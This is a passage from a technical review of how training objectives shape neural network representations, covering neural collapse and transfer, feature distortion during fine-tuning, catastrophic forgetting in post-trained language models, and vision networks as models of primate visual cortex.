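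The pairs make this a fairly mild test, because a network probably needs separate features for aeroplanes and dogs to tell "aeroplane or dog" from "cat or ship". Two models of sports car, by contrast, share most of their features, and ImageNet's labels don't require a network to learn the ones that differ.

Collapse also goes further on easier tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of about 0.0001 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) looked for collapse in image and text classifiers on four benchmarks and found no strong evidence of it within the usual number of training steps. The damage in Kornblith and colleagues' networks therefore came from partial collapse, and the detail that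 seemed missing was probably more often hard to extract than lost.

### When collapse helps transfer

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion: collapse helps a network learn new classes from a few examples. For any two classes they define

V = (v₁ + v₂) / (2D²),

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two classes' features and D is the distance between their means. Smaller values mean tighter, better separated clusters. They prove that a small V on the training classes can be expected to carry over to new ones if the network trained on many classes with many images of each, the new classes come from the same distribution as the old, and the network keeps the means of different classes apart. A handful of examples is then enough to locate each new cluster. With k new classes and n examples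 of each, a classifier that picks the nearest mean has an expected error of at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n). The guarantee is loose. For five classes and five examples each, V must be about 0.001 to guarantee an error below 8%.

Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen classes and tested them on new ones. More training classes gave tighter clusters for the new classes and higher accuracy. The training classes themselves tended to form looser clusters when there were more of them, because the task was harder. So the variety of training classes seems to matter more than how tightly each one clusters. Stopping early to avoid overfitting to the training classes also helped. On the Mini-ImageNet benchmark, picking a network from the first 60 passes through the data raised accuracy with five examples per class from 72.4% to 74.7%.

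Hui and colleagues' argument is about several new classes that cluster around the same mean, whereas Galanti and colleagues' theorem covers new classes that each cluster around their own. When two new classes share a mean, D is zero and the theorem does not apply. The outcome therefore depends on whether the new classes are separate from the training classes or subdivisions of them. A network trained on a hundred dog breeds may well form a neat cluster for an unfamiliar breed, but one trained on "dog" as a single class may put all the breeds in one place. Kornblith and colleagues' results fit this reading. Compared with ordinary softmax, cosine softmax scored 2.5 points lower on CIFAR-10, whose classes are as broad as "dog" and "truck", but 10 points lower on bird species and 23.6 lower on car models.

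What a classifier loses also depends on which differences between images shrink. The probabilities for 1,000 labels depend on at most 999 directions in the space of features. With 2,048 features, variation along at least 1,049 directions has no effect on the output. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, tracked a ResNet-50 during ImageNet training. Variation within classes fell steadily along the directions that separate the class means and kept growing in the rest of the space.

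Xu and Liu also give a reason not to treat class separation as the cause of poor transfer. When they varied the temperature, more collapse went with worse transfer on every measure of collapse they tried. When they instead added a loss term that directly changed how similar a class's images were to one another, the relation reversed for three earlier measures, including one of Kornblith and colleagues'. Pushing a class's images apart therefore does not by itself bring back useful detail. Only Xu and Liu's own index, which ignores any stretching or mixing of the features that a linear head could undo, predicted transfer correctly in both experiments.

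Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied networks trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches of a photograph. They divided the variance of a class along the line joining two class means by the squared distance between the means. This ratio, r, started at roughly 1/2 to 2 and fell to between 1/32 and 1/8 during training, while the variance in all directions together fell only modestly. If the means are known exactly, the chance of mistaking one class for the other is at most 4r/(1 + 4r), which is 11% at r = 1/32 and 33% at r = 1/8.

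In networks trained on artificial images whose colour, background, shape and size varied independently, the directions that separated shapes became almost perpendicular to those that separated colours, and the same was true of the other properties. Such a representation can separate shapes precisely and still keep colour information for another task. Good transfer from few examples therefore requires little variation within each new class along the directions that separate the classes, but it does not require losing detail in other directions.

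### Two representations in one network

Collapse also helps a network detect images unlike any it has trained on. Tight clusters leave wide gaps between them, and an unfamiliar image is more likely to fall into a gap. Harun and colleagues therefore built networks with two representations. To reduce collapse in the encoder, they added a term to its loss that pushes each image's features away from those of its nearest neighbour. They then placed two extra layers with fixed weights between the encoder and the head to encourage collapse there. They used the encoder's features for new tasks, and the extra layers' output for predicting the original labels and detecting unfamiliar images.

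They trained three kinds of network on 100 ImageNet classes and averaged the results over eight other datasets. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that a network classifies as familiar when its threshold is set so that it classifies 95% of the familiar ones correctly.

| Network | Error on trained classes | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 12.2% → 12.6% | 49.5% → 41.9% | 94.9% → 65.1% |
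| ResNet18 | 15.4% → 16.1% | 49.4% → 47.7% | 97.4% → 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 31.8% → 32.0% | 52.7% → 52.6% | 90.2% → 83.2% |

Detection improved in all three networks, but only VGG17 gained much in transfer. That gain may have come from the method's replacement of batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales features using the other images in the same training batch. When Harun and colleagues kept that step and applied the rest of the method to VGG17, transfer error was 52.0%, no better than the unmodified network's. A comparison within the modified VGG17 is stronger evidence that collapse hurts transfer. Transfer error was 41.9% using features from the encoder and 66.4% using features from the collapsed layers after it.

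### Features that the task makes redundant

A network can also lack useful features because it never learned them. Suppose that beak shape and wing pattern each identify every bird in a training set. Once a network has learned beak shape, also learning wing pattern barely lowers the loss. But if all the birds in a new collection have similar beaks, only wing pattern would help tell them apart. Zhang and Bottou point out that combining two representations may help a great deal on other data even when it adds nothing on the training data, and that training does not favour keeping both.

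To find out how much a single training run misses, researchers used ImageNet to train several ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed. They then concatenated the networks' frozen features and trained one linear head on them.

| Representation | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
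| Four ResNet-50s, trained as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

Joining ten networks raised accuracy by 2.8 points on ImageNet and 11.7 on iNaturalist. The wide network has more parameters than the ten together but gained less than a point on iNaturalist, so size does not explain the difference. Architecture does not explain it either, since four networks trained separately did much better than the same four trained as one. In joint training, one component network ended up accounting for nearly all of the performance, and training did little to make the others learn anything it already provided.

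A single training run seems to find some of the missing features and then drop them. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots of a small network during one run with large training steps and joined their features. On tasks with few examples, the joined snapshots did about as well as five separately trained networks and clearly better than the best single snapshot.

The gains carry over to data from new sources. Zhang and Bottou used a tumour-detection benchmark, training on tissue images from three hospitals and testing on images from another. A classifier that started from one ordinary network scored 66.6%, and one that started from twenty joined networks scored 76.5%. Running twenty networks takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a single network to reproduce the outputs of all twenty. A classifier that started from this network scored 73.2%. However, fine-tuning can easily lose the richer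 representation. A joined network did poorly when they fine-tuned it as a whole on a new task. It did well only when they fine-tuned each part separately, froze the parts and then trained a shared head.

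## Fine-tuning that distorts pretrained features

Fine-tuning can damage a pretrained representation even when it already contains everything the new task needs. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explained one way this happens in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They compared fine-tuning a whole network with training only a new head. Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy on data like the new training set, but head-only training often does better on data that differ from it.

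Gradient descent changes the features of some inputs more than others. Suppose the encoder is linear, so that each feature is a weighted sum of the input numbers. A training example can change the encoder's weights only along the direction of its own input. An input at right angles to all the training inputs therefore keeps its original features, however long training lasts. The head adapts to the features that did change, so when a new input points partly outside the directions covered by the training inputs, the head's weights don't fit the unchanged part of its features. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

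### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the true answer is y = x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is zero in all the training data. The encoder computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by a number v. Pretraining has set both b₁ and b₂ to 1/√2, or about 0.71. This feature is ideal because it is proportional to the true answer. Before fine-tuning, v is zero.

If only the head trains, v rises until 0.71v equals 1, at v = 1.41. The model then computes x₁ + x₂, which is correct for every input.

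If everything trains, v and b₁ change, but b₂ stays at 0.71 because x₂ is zero in every example. Let e be the error vb₁ − 1. With very small training steps (gradient flow), and up to a constant factor,

dv/dt = −e b₁ and db₁/dt = −e v.

So v² and b₁² grow at the same rate, and the head squared minus the squared length of the feature, v² − (b₁² + b₂²), keeps its starting value of −1. Training stops when vb₁ = 1. Solving these two equations gives v = 0.88 and b₁ = 1.13, so the model computes x₁ + 0.62x₂. This fits the training data perfectly, but for the input (0, 1) the model outputs 0.62 instead of 1.

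Stopping early would not help, because the coefficient of x₂, 0.71v, climbs from 0 to 0.62 during training and never gets closer to 1 than that. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear encoders with many features. If the pretrained features are perfect and the head starts at random, then under mild conditions fine-tuning has some error outside the training directions at every moment of training, while head-only training ends with none.

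The size of the error depends on where the head starts.

| Starting head | Final head | Final b₁ | Coefficient of x₂ (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.94 | 0.34 | 2.08 |

A head that starts at 1.41 already fits the training data, so the error is zero and training doesn't change any weights. One possible fix is therefore to train the head before training the whole model.

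Head-only training does better in this example because the pretrained feature is good. If the feature had pointed along (1, 2)/√5 instead, head-only training would have produced x₁ + 2x₂, while fine-tuning from a zero head would have produced x₁ + 0.85x₂, which is much closer to the true function.

### Results on ten shifted test sets

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on real image classifiers, mostly ResNet-50s. They trained on six datasets and tested on ten others that differed from them. For example, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings (DomainNet). They also trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

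| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Head-only training beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The largest gap was on DomainNet, where head-only training scored 79.7% and fine-tuning scored 55.5%. But fine-tuning was also worse in-distribution on DomainNet, possibly because the training set had only about 20,000 images. Without DomainNet, the average out-of-distribution gap falls from seven points to five.

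As the theory predicts, early stopping did not close the gap. Even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for head-only training.

Direct measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The in-distribution features moved more, as the theory predicts, but the difference is small. In the linear theory, features change only along the training directions, but real photographs of unfamiliar bears have a lot in common with photographs of familiar ones.

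Training the head first reduced both movements to about 0.001. It also gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of data and took little extra compute. On the North American satellite images, however, it scored 51.8%, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 56.5%, perhaps because the pretrained features were poor for that task.

Fine-tuning beat head-only training in two other tests. With an older encoder, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, it won by 71% to 66% on unfamiliar animals. It also won by 92.3% to 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected in nearly the same way as the CIFAR-10 training data. Head-only training therefore has the advantage only when the pretrained features are good and the new data are very different from the training data.

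The repair also works for language models with a new classification head. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that training the head before fine-tuning changed the features less than ordinary fine-tuning did and gave better results in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

### Forgetting in language models

Most post-training of language models keeps the pretrained output layer instead of adding a new head, so the example with a zero head does not apply directly. But models still lose abilities that the new training doesn't exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. How much they lose seems to depend on the kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards among the main post-training methods. In supervised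 fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. Because a single choice of settings could favour one method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As the new skill improved, scores on the six benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised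 fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two model families with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). For supervised fine-tuning, they used example answers from a model with 70 billion parameters. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, a common method that generates several answers to each prompt and compares their scores. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests.

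| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

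All figures are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement. Supervised fine-tuning gained more than GRPO on instruction following, so GRPO's smaller drops there partly reflect less learning. On Countdown, GRPO gained much more than supervised fine-tuning and caused no measurable forgetting.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. To test many candidates with little compute, they used a small network trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For digits, any answer of the right parity counted as correct, so any even digit was an equally good answer to a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. They compared about 500 saved networks for each method.

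The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original networks, measured only on the digits. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both kinds of training. This measure weighted outputs by the original network's probabilities. Weighting by the fine-tuned network's probabilities gave 93%. Changes in the weights explained 34 to 58%, and changes in internal activity explained 52 to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

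Two networks can solve the task perfectly and still differ greatly in their KL divergence from the original network. Suppose the original network gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2% when shown a 4. The smallest change that makes it always right is to drop the odd digits and raise each even one to 20%. Weighted by the new probabilities, the KL divergence is log(0.20/0.18), or about 0.11. If the training label for every even digit is "0", the network moves towards 100% on that answer, and the divergence approaches log(1/0.18), or about 1.7.

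Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the closest correct distribution for each image and used it to generate labels for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting networks forgot less than those trained by reinforcement learning. So how much a network forgets during supervised fine-tuning depends on the answers it is trained on.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship in their language models. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain only 27% of the variation. However, this correlation combines 18 results from three tasks with very different ranges of KL divergence. For example, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a divergence of 34.9 after training on Countdown with GRPO, and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. When the same model trained on its own correct answers to MMLU, it had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points.

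In their data, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting is about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for each of the other two tasks. Each correlation rests on only six results, and much of it comes from the gap between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. Of the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning they tried, the one with the larger KL divergence often caused less forgetting. KL divergence seems useful for comparing very different methods on one task, but it is not a general measure of damage.

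### Why reinforcement learning stays closer

Sampling answers from a model and keeping only the correct ones removes the wrong answers and preserves the relative probabilities of the right ones, as the rescaling did in the digit example. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution is the closest to the original among those that give only correct answers. They also prove that, under certain conditions, repeated training of this kind converges to the closest correct model that the network can represent. Neural networks do not generally satisfy those conditions, so the theorem explains why training tends toward that model but does not guarantee that it will get there.

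The experiments suggest that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning behave differently because their training answers come from different sources. Reinforcement learning trains on-policy, meaning on answers the current model has just generated. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, it also usually penalises wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences on the chemistry task. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that used both right and wrong answers from elsewhere behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

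Chen and colleagues also tested whether an explicit KL penalty was responsible. Removing it from GRPO made little difference, except in the Llama models trained on instruction following. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found no large effect for image tasks.

When Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on answers that the current model generated at the start of each pass through the data, the models forgot little or nothing. The answers therefore didn't have to be regenerated at every training step, but generating them only once, from the original model, was not enough to prevent forgetting.

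The usual intuition predicts the opposite, that supervised fine-tuning should forget less than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model for giving low probability to any example answer, so it should spread probability widely, while reinforcement learning can concentrate on a few good answers and abandon the rest. Chen and colleagues tested this using bell curves, with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model had only a single peak to move, supervised fine-tuning did forget slightly less, losing 64% of the old peak to cover 90% more of the new one, compared with 70% for reinforcement learning.

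If the model started with two peaks, reinforcement learning could move one towards the new task and largely leave the other alone, whereas supervised fine-tuning lost 12% of the old peak's probability. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a similar model that the reinforcement-learning objective is lowest when the old peak keeps its proper share. But in Chen and colleagues' simulation, reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

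*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier in which several outputs express the same correct answer in different styles. Supervised fine-tuning on correct examples teaches the preferred style as well as the task, and the weight changes from learning that style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewards every correct style equally avoids this if the styles start out equally likely. The analysis covers only one-word outputs and linear models.

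### What changes inside the models

Benchmark scores can fall simply because a model formats its answers differently. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore compared each trained model's internal activity with the original model's on random Wikipedia paragraphs, measuring whether the same paragraphs remained close neighbours. A score of 1 means that the pattern of similarities is unchanged. Models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, while models with similar accuracy on the new task after supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56. A larger internal change does not necessarily mean more damage, since in the digit experiment it predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did.

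Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the features that change during training. They trained each of two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same mathematics data, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. Both methods made the 7-billion-parameter model much better at mathematics, but its score on a common-sense test fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning and only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

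The researchers compared the two models' internal activity using a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the activity of both models with a shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The crosscoder has a separate decoder for each model. For each feature, the researchers divided the size of its weights in the fine-tuned model's decoder by the total size of its weights in both decoders. A value near 0 means that the feature belongs almost entirely to the original model, a value near 0.5 means that the models share it, and a value near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model.

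Most features scored near 0.5 after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning also added many features, which scored above 0.8, and dropped a smaller but noticeable group, which scored near 0. Reinforcement learning added and dropped few. Many of the 50 most distinctive features after supervised fine-tuning appeared early in training and persisted, whereas under reinforcement learning the top 50 changed almost completely between successive checkpoints until late in training.

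Shi and colleagues then selected questions that the model trained by reinforcement learning answered correctly and the original did not. They found a small set of features (50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger) that were more active in the trained model on all five test datasets. Switching these features off made the trained models fail on 14 to 46% of the questions, and amplifying them in the original models corrected 12.5 to 56%. The original models apparently already had much of the necessary information but did not use it. However, borderline multiple-choice answers can flip for many reasons, so it is important to compare these results with the effect of altering the same number of random features.

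A crosscoder can also exaggerate differences between models. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) notes that crosscoders separate one model's features from another's only after researchers correct for artefacts of the sparsity requirement. It also argues that a difference between a base model and a fine-tuned one should count only if it exceeds the differences between repeated training runs. It describes the evidence on reinforcement learning as less settled.

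*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's circuits before and after further training. A circuit here is the set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, that a model relies on for a task. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the circuit for science questions included 297 heads, or 51.6% of the total. After supervised fine-tuning, the new circuit included 52% of those heads. After further training by reinforcement learning, it included 68%. Because the circuits are so large, they would overlap substantially by chance. A random set of heads as big as the supervised model's circuit would include 46% of the original heads, and one as big as the reinforcement-learning model's would include 51%. The supervised model's overlap is only slightly above chance, which could mean either that training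 heavily reorganised the circuit or that the method of finding circuits is imprecise.

In the same experiment, the model trained by reinforcement learning forgot less than the supervised one despite a larger KL divergence from the original model. This is some evidence against a simple link between divergence and forgetting, but it does not directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one.

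### What remains disputed

Researchers dispute whether earlier comparisons tested supervised fine-tuning fairly. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that it causes far less forgetting than people think, and points out that several studies used fixed settings or chose the learning rate by performance on the new task. It cites other recent work in which smaller learning rates reduced forgetting with comparable performance on the new task. Chen and colleagues tried a smaller rate on models trained on their own answers. Forgetting fell, but the models did not reach the same score on the new task, even after more training. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the learning rate, but never below 0.00001 for supervised fine-tuning of language models, so they could have missed a better trade-off at lower rates.

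Reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting may also depend on the tasks being familiar to the model. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose tasks that the model was unlikely to have seen in pretraining and initially did poorly on.

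| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average after all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Training with GRPO caused a loss of almost 11 points, which is about half the loss from supervised fine-tuning but still substantial. The KL penalty helped in this model, but not consistently across the three model sizes tested.

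Luo and colleagues argue that KL divergence on the new task is a reliable guide only when the old and new tasks are similar. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

B√(HD/2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer and D is the average KL divergence per piece of text, measured on the old task. The guarantee is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 100 pieces, D must be no more than 0.0002 to guarantee a loss of at most 10 points. A model can therefore have a much larger divergence and forget little, as in Rojas Nunez and colleagues' experiment.

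Measuring D also requires data from the old tasks, which developers may no longer have. Luo and colleagues' method uses the weights instead. After each task, it identifies the weights that moved most and penalises changes to them during later training. The choice of weights matters, because protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave almost no benefit.

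## Recognition models as models of the brain

Neuroscientists use image classifiers as models of how primates see. The fidelity objective is unusually explicit in this field, where a classifier's internal activity should predict that of recorded neurons and its answers should resemble people's, including their mistakes. But the classifier is trained only on labels. For several years, classifiers that labelled images more accurately also predicted neural activity better, but among the most accurate networks this relationship has weakened and may have reversed.

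Most of the recordings come from the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. It begins in V1, where neurons respond to edges, continues through V2 and V4, and ends in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A linear classifier trained on the activity of IT neurons can recognise objects about as well as people.

### Predicting neurons from network units

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in monkeys' IT cortex. The animals saw 5,760 images of objects such as boats, chairs and faces, at varying sizes and angles and on unrelated backgrounds.

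To score a network, the researchers showed it the same images. For each recording site, they found the weighted sum of the network's outputs that best matched the site's responses to some of the images, and used the same weights to predict its responses to the rest. The score is the share of the variance explained on those new images, after allowing for noise. For example, if 80% of a site's variance is repeatable and the prediction captures 40%, the score is 50%. (A fit this flexible can also find agreement between representations that differ in other ways.)

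Researchers scored nearly 6,000 small networks and found that those that recognised objects better also better predicted neural responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks from a search for good recognition. The networks that were best at recognition predicted IT responses as well as networks selected for predicting them. The search adjusted design choices such as the number of layers but left the filter weights random, so the result concerns selecting networks for a task, not gradient descent.

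A larger network from a similar search explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. A hypothetical observer given only each image's category predicted IT significantly less well. IT neurons therefore carry information about an image beyond its category. A classifier whose features had collapsed completely onto its labels would have lost that information and would presumably predict IT no better than the observer did.

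### Where the trend turns

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) checked whether the relationship still held for modern networks. On three IT datasets from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that scores networks by a similar linear fit, the best neural prediction fell as accuracy on ImageNet rose. They then tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys. Each animal looked at different points in 14 photographs, so the researchers could map which parts of a picture drove the neurons.

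The new recordings showed the same trade-off. A small network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as a much larger one with 84.9%. More training data, newer designs and training without labels did not help. In the maps, the neurons responded to faces, other objects and context associated with faces, whereas the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks often responded to the background, which may explain the trade-off. The evidence comes from few images, though, and from neurons in patches of IT that respond especially to faces.

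Linsley, Feng and Serre (*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, 2025) place the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where networks explained about half of the neural variance. They also tested hundreds of networks from a standard library, of which 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

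In both comparisons, the later or larger network was more accurate but only matched the other in neural prediction. The evidence for an actual decline is that the best neural score at each level of accuracy falls beyond the turning point. On Brain-Score, the network at that point came from a project to improve neural prediction with recurrent connections, which may make the later fall look steeper. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data were each associated with better neural prediction. Among the more accurate ones, none of the design choices examined, including size, architecture and training data, explained the differences in neural prediction.

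People and networks also differ in which parts of a picture they rely on. In an online game called ClickMe, people taught a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the parts of a photograph that identified them. Researchers made similar maps for networks by calculating how strongly a small change in each pixel would change the network's decision, then smoothing the result. The network that agreed best with people explained about half of the variance in their maps, and agreement fell steeply in more accurate networks. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) had already reported this trade-off across 84 networks. Networks used some cues that people mostly ignored, including backgrounds and watermarks.

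### Training networks to look where people look

Fel and colleagues also introduced a repair, the neural harmonizer, which adds the human maps to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖Nᵢ − Hᵢ‖ + λ₂ ‖weights‖²

Nᵢ and Hᵢ are the network's map and the human map at scale i, from fine to coarse, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each extra term. Before comparing the maps, the method rescales each to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and keeps only the values above the mean. Training therefore penalises a network for relying on parts of a picture that people ignored, even if its label is right.

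In 2023, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks of different designs in this way, using human maps for 200,000 of the ImageNet images. The harmonised networks predicted the neurons' activity significantly better than the best ordinary network on all three sets of recordings. Fel and colleagues report that the method also improved accuracy on ImageNet.

This is the same kind of repair as rewarding a street-scene codec for reconstructing the picture, because the loss now includes some of what the task left out. The neural test is reasonably independent of the repair, since the networks were trained on people's clicks, not on data from monkeys' neurons. The repair worked with existing designs, so architecture is probably not the main obstacle. However, the results do not show that ordinary training destroyed an earlier match, because the human maps supplied new information and the comparison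 used finished networks rather than stages of one network's training.

### A fall, a plateau or a limit of the measure

Comparing public networks mixes many differences in design and training. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves under controlled conditions. They scored each network on how well it predicted neurons in four visual areas and how closely its pattern of confusions between objects matched primates'. With C as the training compute in units of 10¹³ operations, the scores followed

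neurons: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^−0.16

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 C^−0.06

where 1 is the highest possible score. By these formulas, going from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations raises the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.45 but the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.54. More data helped more than more parameters. This looks like a plateau, though a curve of this form can level off but never turn down, so the fit itself could not have revealed a decline.

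Similarity to the brain rose with scale in one family of networks. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) varied the model size, training length and type of training images for DINOv3, a model that learns from images without labels. The models most similar to the human brain were the largest ones, trained on the most images of the kind people usually see. They matched early sensory areas first and needed far more training to match later areas such as the prefrontal cortex.

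A different measure also suggests that more accurate networks are less similar to the brain. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) took two categories at a time, such as cars and chairs, and found the direction in each representation that best separated them. An image's position along that direction shows how car-like or chair-like it is in that representation. They then correlated these positions between a network and a monkey within each category, so that separating the categories correctly was not enough to produce a high score. The average score was 0.57 between two monkeys but only 0.29 between networks and monkeys. Across 43 networks, the similarity to monkeys fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.70. Training on larger datasets did not increase it.

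Some scores may no longer separate good models from better ones. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann et al., 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. In almost every brain region, the best models' linear predictions were at least as good as predictions from another person's brain. Several very different models were statistically tied with the best one. Such saturation is a less convincing explanation for the trend in monkey IT, where about half of the variance remained unexplained at the turning point.

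Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test. For each brain region, they measure how similar its activity is to activity in every other region of another person's brain, which gives the region a characteristic pattern of high and low similarities. A model layer that matches the region should produce the same pattern. The patterns were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them, and models with tied scores differed widely.

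The choice of task also matters, and a less demanding task can produce a better match. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, replaced ImageNet's 1,000 labels with 2 to 64 broad ones. To create these labels, they split the images at the median along each of the main directions of variation in an existing network's features, so three splits gave eight classes. They then trained networks from scratch on these labels.

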